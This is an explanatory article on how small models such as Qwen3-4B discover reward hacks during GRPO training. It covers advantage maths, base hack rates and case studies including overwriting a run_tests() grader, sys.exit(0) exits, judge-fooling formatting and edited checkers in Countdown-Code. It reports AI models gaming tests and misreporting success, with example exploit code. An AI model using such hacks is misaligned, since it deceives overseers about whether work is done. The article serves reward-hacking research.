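# Getting small language models to discover reward hacks during reinforcement learning

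## Why a weak model may never find an exploit

Reinforcement learning is a standard way to improve language models at mathematics and programming. The model attempts each problem many times, an automatic check scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. A program that passes its tests has usually solved the problem, but a model that finds a way to pass without solving it gets the same reward. Researchers would like to study this kind of cheating in small models, which are cheap to train and have weights that anyone can download. But small models often never try the cheat, so training has no successful attempts at it to make more likely.

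One such cheat is a single line of Python, `sys.exit(0)`. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained open models on competition programming problems in an environment they had deliberately made vulnerable to this cheat and others. The environment grades a submission by running it with a set of assertions, statements that stop the program with an error if an output is wrong. By convention, a program returns the code 0 if it ends normally and some other number if it ends in an error. A submission that calls `sys.exit(0)` ends the run before the first assertion and returns 0, so the grader records a pass. The training environment in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), which uses different problems, has the same vulnerability.

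*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) defines this sort of behaviour with two scores. The proxy reward is the score used in training: 1 if the tests report success and 0 otherwise. The true reward is 1 only if the answer solves the problem as originally set, and the model never sees it during training. A reward hack, or exploit, is an answer with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The early exit qualifies because the tests report success but the problem remains unsolved. The definition does not depend on intention, so a wrong program that passes a thin set of tests by luck also counts. Developers train on a proxy because the true reward is hard to compute in most practical settings.

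### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Much of the work on small models uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, or a close variant of it. For each problem the model first samples a group of G complete answers, known as rollouts. The check gives each answer a reward r. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean reward μ from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely the rewards spread:

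advantage = (r − μ) / σ

Every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage. The final step adjusts the model's weights to make tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. PPO, an older method, trains a second network to estimate how good an answer should be. GRPO doesn't need that network because it uses the group's average as the baseline. The objective also includes a KL penalty, which grows as the model's answers drift away from those of the model it started from. A coefficient, beta, scales this penalty; *DeepSeekMath* used a beta of 0.04.

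If all 16 answers in a group fail, every reward equals the group mean of 0, so the advantages are all zero and the rewards have no effect on the model. As *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes, only the KL term still acts on such a group, and it pulls the model back towards its starting point. The advantages are also all zero when all 16 answers pass. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the chance that a group has all-zero advantages as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance that a single answer passes and G is the group size. If a model can pass a problem only by an exploit that it produces once in a thousand answers, about 98% of its groups of 16 on that problem have all-zero advantages.

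Variants of the algorithm differ in how they handle groups whose answers all get the same reward, but they don't remove the difficulty. DAPO, the variant that Golechha and colleagues used, discards these groups and samples others, which saves computation but cannot supply an exploit that the model never writes. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes scoring every failure as −1 regardless of the rest of the group, so that a group of failures pushes the model away from what it has just written. On average, this raises the chance of at least one success per group. But the push toward a very rare answer is proportional to how often the model already gives that answer, so it starts out tiny.

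If just one answer in the group passes, it gets a large advantage. With pass-or-fail rewards, Bay and Yearick's expressions simplify so that when k of the G answers pass, each passing answer has an advantage of √((G − k)/k). An exploit that is the only success in a group of 16 therefore gets √15, or about 3.9, and each of the 15 failures gets about −0.26. (Some implementations calculate the standard deviation slightly differently and arrive at 3.75.) If the same exploit turns up on an easier problem, where eight other answers pass honestly, its advantage falls to √(7/9), or about 0.9. That is less than a quarter of the reinforcement it got as the only success, and each of the eight honest solutions gets the same amount, so the model mostly learns to program from that group.

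So GRPO reinforces an exploit most on problems that the model cannot solve. Part of the effect comes from dividing by the standard deviation, a step that some researchers leave out. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes the drawback that questions with only a few correct answers then count for less. Even without the division, the lone exploit has an advantage of 0.94, against 0.44 in the easier group. The training problems in *Shallow Beliefs* are an extreme case because their test cases are deliberately incorrect. A correct program should fail them, so few responses other than exploits should earn reward.

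*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested how problem difficulty affects reward hacking. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using other language models to judge its answers. Such judges sometimes accept junk, such as a lone opening brace, as a correct solution. On hard problems, which the model had solved once or twice in eight tries, an accepted junk answer received about 2.6 times the advantage it received on easy ones. After the model was fine-tuned to produce such answers occasionally, exploits took hold in 12 of 21 runs on the hard problems and in none of the 12 on the easy problems. The two sets of problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap, but its direction matches what the advantage calculation predicts.

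A weak model fails more problems than a strong one, so it would gain more reward from an exploit, but it may never produce one.

### How often a rare answer turns up

Write p for the base hack rate, the share of a model's answers that contain a working exploit before any reinforcement learning. The chance of seeing at least one exploit in N rollouts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

A modest training run might last 200 steps and sample 256 rollouts per step, for example 16 answers to each of 16 problems. The table shows the formula's results for such a run if p stays at its initial value.

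| Base hack rate | Chance of an exploit in one step | Chance of an exploit in 200 steps | Exploits expected in 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | nearly 100% | 512 |
| 0.1% | 23% | nearly 100% | 51 |
| 0.01% | 2.5% | 99% | 5 |
| 1 in a million | 0.03% | 5% | 0.05 |

If a model has a 0.1% chance of finding the exploit on each attempt, it finds it about once every four steps. If the chance is one in a million, 19 out of 20 runs finish without a single example. The training records from those runs would not show that the environment could be exploited, and a researcher might well conclude that the model was honest.

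A model also needs far more than one rewarded example to learn an exploit. At the low learning rates usual in this kind of training, one rewarded answer changes the weights only slightly, and the next hundred groups may provide no learning signal or may reward something else. To measure how many rewarded examples their model needed, Lyu and colleagues calculated the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. They multiplied the number of rollouts per step by the rate at which the model produced a given kind of junk answer and the rate at which the judge accepted it. In their main runs, no exploit took hold if it started below 1.92 expected rewards per step of 256 rollouts, or about 0.75%. Those that did take hold had first collected between 234 and 804 rewards. The time this took was inversely proportional to the starting rate, as one would expect if learning needs a roughly fixed number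 of rewards.

Only the top row of the table appears comfortably above those figures. A base hack rate of 0.1% yields about 51 exploits in 200 steps, well short of 234, although the rate would climb as the early rewards took effect, and a longer run or a higher learning rate would help. The thresholds come from one small model, one learning rate and runs of 300 steps, so they can't be assumed to hold in a coding environment. The untreated model in the same experiments was far below them. Lyu and colleagues sampled 174,760 answers from it and found any of the 14 kinds of rubbish they were looking for in only 19, about 0.01%. No exploit took hold in three control runs that started from a model fine-tuned only on its own correct answers, with no rubbish mixed in.

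Researchers call this failure an exploration bottleneck: reinforcement learning does not teach a behaviour because the model samples it too rarely, or never.

### An optimum that sampling does not reach

One might suspect that the KL penalty is to blame, since it holds the model close to where it started, and where it started it did not cheat. The mathematics points elsewhere. Consider the plain version of the objective, which is the expected reward minus beta times the KL divergence from the starting model. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, restate a known result about the answer distribution that maximises it. For each problem, one maximises

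Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

over the probabilities π(y) of all possible answers y, where π₀ is the starting model and the probabilities must sum to 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) = constant, and hence

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( r(y) / β )

At the optimum, each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(reward / beta), rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1. With a reward of 1 and the beta of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*, the multiplier is e^25, about 72 billion. If the model can pass a problem only by an exploit with a starting probability of one in a million, the exploit ends up outweighing all the failing answers together by about 72,000 to 1, so the optimal policy uses it more than 99.99% of the time. Beta would have to exceed about 0.07 for the exploit's probability to end up below one half. GRPO's division by the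 standard deviation gives extra weight to very easy and very hard problems, so the formula doesn't exactly describe what GRPO optimises, but it is close enough to show that the best policy is to cheat, even for a model that almost never does so at the start. A run that ends with the model failing honestly has stopped far short of that optimum because its samples never contained the exploit.

The formula also implies that, on problems the model can solve, the optimum keeps the initial ratio of honest solutions to exploits, because both earn the same reward and so receive the same multiplier. If the model starts out solving a problem one time in ten and cheating one time in a million, honest solutions still outnumber exploits by 100,000 to 1 at the optimum. Actual training can widen that ratio. Li and colleagues show that under ordinary gradient steps, for a single problem considered alone,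 the more probable of two equally rewarded answers becomes more probable relative to the other.

The discussion so far treats each problem separately, but a real model answers every problem with the same weights. The early exit works on any problem in a vulnerable environment, so rewarding it on one problem should make it more likely on the others. Li and colleagues tested this idea on a network of 101,706 parameters that answers 64 single-digit multiplication problems. Their checker accepted the right product and one planted wrong answer for each problem, and they varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the network's rewarded answers were wrong. After GRPO training, that share had fallen by 10 percentage points when each wrong answer worked on only one problem, and had risen by 66 points when a single wrong answer worked on all of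 them. Training on problems that accept a given wrong answer raises its probability, while training on problems that reject it lowers it. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer no longer affected the result.

The result supports the expectation about universal exploits, with some reservations. Whether hacking ended above or below its starting level depended on the learning rate, and with a different optimiser at a cautious setting, the rise for a fully shared wrong answer was indistinguishable from zero. More importantly here, Li and colleagues planted the wrong answers beforehand by supervised training, so the network never had to discover them. Training on other problems also reinforces an answer in proportion to its probability on those problems. Sharing can therefore make an exploit spread quickly once the model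 produces it fairly often, but it does very little for an exploit with a one-in-a-million probability.

### Knowledge, ability and inclination

Three quite different conditions can leave p close to zero, and they call for different remedies.

The model may not know the exploit. Almost any model trained on code has seen `sys.exit(0)`, but it may not know that the call will satisfy a grader. Another exploit in Golechha and colleagues' environment requires more knowledge. The submission has to write a file named conftest.py, which the testing software loads automatically, and use it to change the recorded outcome of each test to "passed". A model that doesn't know this mechanism is unlikely to write the file by chance.

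A model may also know of an exploit and be unable to carry it out. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own faulty checker. The easiest exploit requires only a particular string in a comment. The best open coding models find others relatively difficult, including one that targets a checker that computes its expected outputs from the same inputs it passes to the submission. A small model that attempts one of these harder exploits and gets a detail wrong scores 0, the same as if it had not tried.

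A model may also know an exploit and be capable of it, but be disinclined to use it. Developers train chat models to do what users ask, and users who ask for a working program seldom want one that exits early. Evidence that inclination is a separate factor comes from EleutherAI, which fine-tuned models on one set of exploits and tested them on others. The Qwen models hacked significantly more than before only when the prompt explicitly asked them to, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS models did so whether or not they were asked. The Qwen models had evidently learned something from the fine-tuning that they did not use unless asked.

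Each of these conditions produces the same group of 16 zeros, so GRPO treats them identically. A researcher can roughly distinguish them by sampling from the model before training begins. If p jumps when the prompt asks for a hack without describing one, the model lacked the inclination. If p rises only when the prompt describes the exploit, the model lacked the knowledge. If the model still fails when given a full description and a request, it probably lacks the ability.

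The usual response to a low p is a bootstrap, which is any help that gets the model to produce the exploit often enough for reward to reinforce it. A hack hint is text in the prompt that describes the exploit or points towards it. It supplies knowledge and, if it includes working code, much of the ability. Seeded demonstrations are worked examples of the exploit that researchers add to the model's fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning, and they can supply knowledge, ability and inclination. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) trains the model on generated articles, blog posts and papers that state facts about the exploits, so that it knows them without a hint in the prompt. In principle, SDF supplies knowledge without changing inclination.

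Demonstrations work through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given answers and involves no reward. SFT has no exploration bottleneck because it raises the probability of whatever text the researcher supplies, even text the model would not have written in a million attempts. A researcher who only wanted a small model that cheats could fine-tune it on a few thousand examples of cheating.

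Researchers go to the trouble of reinforcement learning because they want a model that came about in a way that a dangerous future model plausibly might. Golechha and colleagues call such models "model organisms", by analogy with the animals that biologists study in place of people. They argue that if the training histories match, the internal workings may roughly match too, and findings about one model are more likely to hold for the other. They also want model organisms to be cheap, so that they can make many of them and change one thing at a time, which is a reason to use small models.

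The worry is emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. Early demonstrations relied on SFT. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code went on to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. In 2025, as Golechha and colleagues recount, Anthropic reported that models which had learned to hack in its own production training environments also became misaligned on unrelated evaluations. A developer is unlikely to deliberately fine-tune a product on thousands of examples of cheating, but could easily overlook a hole in a training environment. It therefore matters whether misbehaviour learned from reward spreads in the same way as misbehaviour learned by copying. Testing this requires models that learned to hack from reward alone, because a model that first needed demonstrations has already done some copying.

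## Qwen3 models left to find exploits unaided

Much of the evidence on whether a small model can find an exploit from reward alone comes from Qwen3, a family of open-weight models made by Alibaba. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. In the first experiments with one coding environment, Qwen3-4B learned to cheat within about 100 training steps in every run that used the standard prompt and no countermeasures. In another environment, models at least twice that size learned to cheat very slowly or not at all.

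### A test function that the answer can replace

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, wanted an environment in which a small model would learn to hack with no demonstrations of hacking and no request for it. They took medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Their environment defines a function called `run_tests()`, which holds the test cases as assertions, then runs the model's answer, and then calls `run_tests()` to grade it. In Python, a later definition of a function replaces an earlier one with the same name. An answer that includes its own `run_tests()` therefore decides what the final call does. On a problem about finding a median, an answer like this one would earn full reward:

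```python
class Solution:
    def findMedianSortedArrays(self, nums1, nums2):
        return 0

def run_tests():
    pass
```

The prompt gives the problem, the name of the method to write and a statement that the solution "will be evaluated by calling a function called run_tests()". It does not mention that the answer may define that function. The researchers count an answer as a hack if it fails the real tests, defines `run_tests()` and passes its own version. If a correct answer also defines the function, they count it as an attempted hack.

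A pass earns a reward of 3, and any answer in the right code format earns another 0.5. After GRPO's rescaling, rewards of 3.5 and 0.5 produce the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. Training lasted 200 steps, with 16 answers per problem and a learning rate of 0.00007. It used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The LoRA rank, which determines the number of added weights, was 32. The researchers switched off the model's "thinking" mode, so it wrote its code without reasoning first. A run took about three hours on four H200 graphics processors.

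Before training, 0.09% of the model's answers contained a hack or an attempted hack. The batch size of 256 counts answers, so the model had 256 chances per step to find the exploit. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), a follow-up in the same environment, describes each step as 16 problems with 16 answers each. If the batch size counted problems, each step would have produced 4,096 answers, giving the model 16 times as many chances.

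With 256 answers per step, an average step contains 0.23 hacks or attempts, and about one step in five contains any. Discovery within 200 steps is therefore nearly certain, but there are few examples to learn from. If the rate had stayed at its initial 0.09%, the model would have produced only 18 to 23 hacks or attempts in the first 80 to 100 steps. By that point in training, hacks already outnumbered correct answers. The initial rate is also about an eighth of the lowest starting rate at which an exploit took hold in the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, who used a smaller model on mathematics.

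The rate must have climbed early. Wong and colleagues report that the model was solving about 35% of problems when hacking broke out, so hacks had to rise from 0.09% of answers to more than 35%. That takes between eight and nine doublings, or one roughly every ten steps. With perfectly steady growth, the run would have produced about ten hacks or attempts in its first 20 steps and about 370 by the time they made up a tenth of all answers. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, exploits were rewarded 234 to 804 times before taking hold, a range that includes 370. The two experiments may therefore disagree less than their starting rates suggest, although real training curves are much rougher than this.

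The 0.09% figure may rest on a single answer, because the researchers sampled ten answers to each of the 113 evaluation problems, and one answer in 1,130 is 0.09%. If so, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.002% and 0.5%. The low end is unlikely, because at 0.002% more than half of all runs would reach step 80 without a single example of the hack, yet it emerged in every run that used these problems with the standard prompt and no countermeasures.

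After training, the models hacked about 79% of the time on the evaluation problems. In a further 14% they solved the problem but replaced the test function anyway, so they tried to control the grading in about 93% of answers. The rate was about 0% for both the untrained model and the no-hack baseline, which was trained the same way but with the loophole closed. During evaluation the researchers replaced the name `run_tests` with names from a list of ten, such as `verify_answer`, so the models had learned to overwrite whichever function the prompt named.

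Some of the replacement functions contained only `pass` or `return`. Some printed results without checking them, or checked them against wrong answers that matched the model's own mistakes. Others tested only the simple examples from the problem statement, which is close to what a conscientious programmer might write after reading that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the code. This suggests how the first rewards could have come about without the model trying to cheat. An untrained model occasionally adds a few tests of its own, the tests are too weak to catch its error, and the wrong answer passes.

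A result from one of the countermeasures in *Steering RL Training* fits this account. A perfect detector removed every hack from the training updates, but hacking still rose slowly to 0.9%. Correct answers that also replaced the tests stayed in, and the model began replacing the tests more often. This is probably because, once the incorrect answers that defined `run_tests()` were removed, nearly all the remaining ones were correct and earned full reward.

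Once hacks begin to appear, they are hard to stop. In one run, the researchers simulated a monitor that was 90% accurate, and its penalty cancelled the main reward for nine hacks in ten. A penalized hack earned 0.5 and an unpenalized one earned 3.5, for an average of 0.8. This was still more than the 0.5 earned by a failed honest answer, so hacking spread.

### What happens when the problems get easier

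The 2025 experiments used three runs per condition. The follow-up used ten and doubled training to 400 steps. Each run had a different random seed, which mainly changes the order of the training problems. All ten runs learned to hack on the standard problems, about 20% of which the untrained model solved. Wong and colleagues then mixed in easier problems, keeping the total number the same, until the untrained model solved 49%. Only six of the ten runs learned to hack on this set, and hacking appeared about 70 steps later on average.

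With so few runs, the gap between ten and six is weak evidence by itself (Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.09). The delay is much stronger evidence, with a reported p-value below 0.001. Both results are consistent with the advantage calculation, in which honest solutions in the same group weaken the reinforcement of a hack. The four runs that did not learn to hack do not seem to have just needed more time. When the researchers extended training on the easy set from 400 to 800 steps, hacking rates on the test problems changed little.

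The researchers had filtered the standard problems, removing every one that the model solved in all 16 attempts and leaving 992 for training. They report that the set had to be difficult enough to produce hacking within a reasonable number of steps. The ten-out-of-ten success rate therefore comes from an environment that its designers had adjusted until hacking appeared. It is good evidence that a four-billion-parameter model can find an exploit by itself, but not of how often one would do so in an unadjusted environment.

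Another group reproduced the main result in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2026). They trained Qwen3-4B on the same loophole, and its hacking rate rose from 0% to 49.8%. The rate was similar, 53.6%, when the system prompt explicitly prohibited hacking. When they added a KL penalty with a beta of 0.05, hacking stayed at 0% under every prompt they tried.

With a beta this small, the theoretical optimum on a problem the model cannot solve is still to hack. The penalty can still lead to that last result by slowing the model's progress toward the optimum, so that the run ends long before the model reaches it. Zhao and colleagues found signs of this slowing in the model's honest work too. Its accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's under every prompt, whereas plain GRPO had raised it from 38.0% to 45.4% under the training prompt. Wong and colleagues' follow-up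 runs also included a KL penalty and hacked anyway, so the strength of the penalty matters more than whether there is one.

The follow-up contains two further environments in which Qwen3-4B learned to hack without help, but these hacks were easier to find because reinforcement learning only had to amplify existing habits. In one, the model answers medical questions from patients who suggest a diagnosis, and it earns half the full reward for agreeing with a patient who is wrong. The untrained model already did this sometimes. In the other, the model writes short biographies and can raise its score by inventing details, which language models tend to do anyway.

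### Is the function's name a hint?

*Steering RL Training* names the function that the model has to overwrite in its prompt, although it presents the overwriting of tests as behaviour that emerged without prompting. The researchers tried two other wordings, with one run each. In the "aware" wording, they told the model that a function called `run_tests()` in its answer would overwrite the one used for grading, which is plainly a hack hint. In the "detailed" wording, they explained that `run_tests()` checks the test cases with assertions and raises an error if any fail. The model learned to hack within 200 steps in both runs, but its hacking rate reached only about 21% with the detailed wording, against 79% with the original.

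The researchers wrote the detailed wording to rule out confusion about what the function was for. A model that knows the function must raise an error has less reason to write one that only prints results, so some drop would be expected if misunderstanding accounted for part of the 79%. But misunderstanding can hardly account for the 21% rate with the detailed wording, which is still far above the starting rate. Chance could also explain the drop, because there was only one run, and a run in which hacking took off late would end with a low rate.

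The researchers also tested two loopholes in which the prompt included a test function with ten of the test cases, and the model was supposed to return the function with its answer. The model learned to hack these too, but it sometimes altered the tests before any training. It also sometimes left them out, which could have been a trick or an oversight. The researchers had to add a reward for including the function. They settled on the `run_tests()` loophole partly because the untrained model almost never used it.

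The exploit requires the name of the grader's test function. A model that had never seen the name would have to guess it, and a wrong guess earns nothing. The sentence that gives it also draws attention to the grading, which an ordinary programming exercise does not mention. In the researchers' favour, the sentence does not reveal that a second definition replaces the first, and about 99.9% of untrained answers make no use of it. The researchers also point out that realistic coding tasks, such as proposed changes to a shared codebase, often name the functions or files that will check the work.

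Naming the evaluation function in the prompt could have helped Qwen3-4B find the exploit, even though the base rate was low. If the sentence containing the name raised the rate from one in a million to one in a thousand, nearly every untrained answer would still ignore it, but a 200-step run that would probably never have seen the exploit would be almost certain to see it. Measuring this effect would require a run with the loophole open and the name withheld. The no-hack baseline does not isolate the effect, because its training prompts did not mention an evaluation function and its loophole was also closed. The name is best treated as a very weak hint, since the prompt identified the function to target but did not describe the exploit, give an example of it or encourage its use.

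### A judge fooled after 400 steps

A run can also appear free of exploits for a long time and then change abruptly. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case that arose by accident in a project on teaching models to decline questions they cannot answer. The project used GRPO to train four base models on four mixtures of rewards, for a total of 16 runs. In one run, Qwen3-4B answered general-knowledge questions from the HotpotQA dataset, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each answer was correct by comparing it with a reference answer.

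The share of HotpotQA answers that GPT-4o accepted barely changed for about 400 steps, then rose from about 30% to about 95% within a few hundred more. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions not used in training, it rose from about 5% to about 95%.

The model had not become more knowledgeable. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of its answers, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer, slightly fewer than before training. The training curve shows 95% acceptance, but Su relies on the fixed sample as the cleaner measurement. The layout of the model's answers had changed. In HotpotQA, 59% of its answers used section headers, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented "key context" section. GPT-4o's mistakes were consistent, with an acceptance rate between 32% and 34% when Su had it grade the same SimpleQA answers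 five times.

To test whether the layout was responsible, Su asked GPT-4o to add headers and bullet points to the untrained model's answers without changing their content. The acceptance rate rose from 5.3% to 17.3% on SimpleQA and from 24.0% to 31.3% on HotpotQA. The gains were larger when GPT-5 did the rewriting, so the rewriters may occasionally have added correct information. However, many of the hacking model's own answers were accepted even though few were correct, and that result does not depend on the rewriting test.

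This exploit gives a weaker training signal than overwriting the tests. Replacing `run_tests()` works essentially every time, so a single example stands out from the failures around it, whereas a header only makes acceptance somewhat more likely. If layout raises the acceptance rate on HotpotQA by seven points, most well-formatted wrong answers still fail, and many plain answers pass because they are right. The model may have produced headers from the start, with the added reward too small to stand out. Alternatively, the combination that fooled the judge best may have been so rare that the run needed 400 steps to find it. Su's measurements do not distinguish between these explanations, but in either case a researcher who had stopped at step 200, where the runs in *Steering RL Training* ended, would have recorded a model that did not hack.

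Counting the exploit as one run in 16 slightly understates its frequency, because four of the runs used only a mathematics reward that did not involve the judge. At most 12 runs could therefore have rewarded the model for pleasing the judge. Only four trained on HotpotQA alone, one for each base model. In the mixed runs, HotpotQA supplied 40% or 45% of the training data, so they would have needed about 900 to 1,000 steps to produce as many judged HotpotQA answers as the hacking run produced in 400.

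Each of the other 15 runs in the sweep used a different model or mixture of rewards, so the sweep cannot show what would have happened if Su had repeated the same run. Wong and colleagues did repeat runs, and on their easier problems, ten that differed only in their seed split six to four. In one run of the 2025 experiments, the model failed to find the hack within 200 steps even though its system prompt stated that its sole objective was to pass the evaluation tests. In other runs with that prompt, the model did find it. A single run can therefore show that a model is able to find an exploit, but it is weak evidence that a model won't. After the incident, Su switched to a much shorter grading prompt and did not see the behaviour again in many later runs.

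### Twenty-six exploits instead of one

EleutherAI, an open research group, had much more trouble getting Qwen3 models to hack. Its testbed, djinn, is the collection of faulty checkers mentioned earlier. The first version had about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Each problem has a flawed checker and a secure one, and an answer counts as a hack if it passes only the flawed one. The problem descriptions contain clues to the flaw, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages, so a careful reader could work out the exploit.

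A later report from EleutherAI, on an expanded version with some 1,200 problems, lists the exploits. A few of them show how varied they are:

| Exploit type | Flaw in the checker | What the answer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Process exit | Looks only at the program's exit code | Call `sys.exit(0)` |
| Test skipping | Counts a skipped test as a pass | Signal a skip on every test |
| Error code abuse | Accepts the text `ERROR_CODE_42` as a success | Return that text for every input |
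| Filesystem exposure | Saves the expected outputs in a predictable file | Read the file |
| Import side channel | Stores each expected output in a helper module | Import the module and return the value |
| Validator honour system | Lets the answer supply the function that approves it | Supply one that always approves |

The researchers first tried reinforcement learning, mainly on Qwen3 8B and 14B. They tested single attempts and multiple attempts with feedback, and varied the proportions of exploit types and the training settings. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt explicitly told them to look for hacks. The researchers did not want to rely on such a prompt because they thought it was too unlike how developers train real coding models.

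In one example run, the gap between the rewards from the flawed checker and the secure one grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself. Even that gap overstates how much the model hacked, because many of the answers behind it were genuine attempts with bugs that the flawed checker's limited tests missed.

EleutherAI then tried supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't require models to discover exploits themselves. It trained models for ten passes over 371 examples covering 13 exploit types, and tested them on the 13 other types. When the prompt told them to look for exploits, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded about 35% of the time. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS 20B still exploited the flaw in about 25% of cases, while Qwen3 32B did so in fewer than 5%. Since the two models did equally well when asked, the gap must come from inclination. Fine-tuning seems mostly to have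 made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find on request. A few exploits were exceptions, such as replacing the checker's comparison functions, which both models managed only after fine-tuning.

EleutherAI's researchers suspect the same reluctance explains why the Qwen models learned so slowly from reward. They moved on to GPT-OSS. In the later report they used fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, partly because it was cheaper and more predictable and partly because of software problems.

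### Why one environment produced hacking and the other did not

Qwen3-4B ended up trying to take over the grading in 93% of its answers in the `run_tests()` environment, so a general reluctance in Qwen models can't be the whole explanation. Lack of ability doesn't explain it either, because Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite the tests there while the larger 8B and 14B models struggled on djinn. EleutherAI also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, the smallest model it tried, but set it aside as not capable enough because it failed to find many types of hack.

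Djinn's prompts also revealed at least as much. In the later version, the clue attached to each problem gives enough information to carry out the exploit, not just the name of a function. The problems were also hard enough to favor hacking. EleutherAI kept only those that a much larger model, DeepSeek V3, had failed to solve, so a small model's hack would often have been the only success in its group and received the largest possible advantage.

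The two environments differ most in how many separate exploits the model has to discover. The later report measured GPT-OSS 20B at the start of its fine-tuning and found exploits in about 0.03% of its answers to problems with unfamiliar exploit types. In a reinforcement learning run at that rate, with 256 answers per step shared equally among 26 types, each type would get about ten answers per step, and the model would find each exploit an average of 0.6 times over 200 steps. In the `run_tests()` environment, the same total number of answers would contain about 46 hacks or attempts even if the rate there never rose, and all of them would reinforce the same behavior. The 0.03% comes from a different model, so the comparison is only illustrative, but at any similar rate, dividing the answers among 26 types would leave too few examples of each exploit for the model to learn it.

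Djinn also penalizes a model for using an exploit on the wrong problem. In the later version, each flawed checker is vulnerable to only one type of exploit. Returning `ERROR_CODE_42` works on problems whose checker accepts it and counts as a wrong answer everywhere else. Training on those other problems makes the model less likely to return it. Overwriting `run_tests()` works on every problem, so training never discourages it in this way. The planted wrong answers in Li and colleagues' multiplication network showed the same contrast.

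To do well on djinn, a model has to learn the more general skill of reading each problem for signs of a flaw and using what it finds. Success on one exploit type would have to make success on the others more likely. EleutherAI measured this transfer in its fine-tuning experiment and found little of it in Qwen3 32B without an instruction to look for hacks. The reluctance that EleutherAI suspects may therefore matter a great deal when there are many exploits but hardly at all when there is one, since a model that needs only one exploit doesn't have to apply what it learned to others.

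This explanation fits the evidence, but nobody designed these experiments to test it. The two environments also differ in their problems, model sizes and training settings. EleutherAI varied the proportions of the exploit types in its failed runs, which should have helped if the number of types were the only obstacle. A cleaner test would be to train Qwen3-4B on djinn problems that all share one flaw, using the settings that worked for `run_tests()`.

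The other difference is how easily a model can produce the exploit by accident. EleutherAI examined the reasoning that GPT-OSS 20B wrote before its successful exploits, and the early ones mostly looked unintended. At one early checkpoint, 62.5% of 56 exploits followed reasoning that contained no word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". At a later checkpoint, when the model hacked much more often, only 16.7% of 192 exploits followed such reasoning. If first discoveries are usually accidents, the exploits that models find unaided will be those that resemble ordinary programming.

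The validator honour system is the exploit type in djinn most similar to the `run_tests()` hack, since in both cases the answer supplies the function that approves it. GPT-OSS 20B produced no exploits of this type at the first three checkpoints that EleutherAI sampled, despite the clues in the prompts. Programmers often add a few tests below their code, but they seldom have a reason to write a function solely to mark the code as correct.

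## Seeding with demonstrations in the Countdown-Code experiments

If a model never tries an exploit, researchers can show it a few examples first. Khalifa and colleagues found that very few are needed, although they were studying accidental exposure to hacks. Before reinforcement learning, developers often train a small model on answers written by a stronger one, which is called distillation. If the stronger model sometimes cheats, its hacks end up in the training data. The researchers studied how a small number of these hacks affects the later reinforcement learning.

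### An arithmetic puzzle with an editable checker

The Countdown-Code environment is based on a number game in which the player must reach a target by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing a few given numbers, using each exactly once. The model receives the puzzle as two Python files. `solution.py` contains the numbers, the target and a blank expression to fill in, and `test.py` contains a function that checks the expression. The model has to return both files, and the environment runs the returned solution against the returned checker. If the check passes, the proxy reward is 1. To calculate the true reward, the researchers test the expression against the original numbers and target.

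One puzzle asks for 57 from the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10. An honest answer leaves `test.py` alone and fills in `solution.py` like this:

```python
numbers = [6, 83, 96, 10]; target = 57; expr = "83 - 96/6 - 10"
```

The original checker extracts the numbers from the expression and confirms that they are the four in the puzzle. It then checks that the expression contains only arithmetic symbols, evaluates it and compares the result with the target. Here 96/6 is 16, and 83 − 16 − 10 is 57, so both rewards are 1.

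The table shows four ways to get a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0 on the same puzzle. Trained models produced the first and third, and the other two are illustrations.

| Hack | What the model returns | Why the check passes |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the checker | `expr = ""` and a checker that only contains `return True` | The new checker accepts anything |
| Remove a rule | `expr = "57"` and a checker that no longer looks at which numbers were used | 57 equals the target |
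| Change the target | `target = 175` and `expr = "96+83+6-10"` | The expression equals 175 |
| Change the numbers | `numbers = [50, 7]` and `expr = "50+7"` | The expression uses both numbers and equals 57 |

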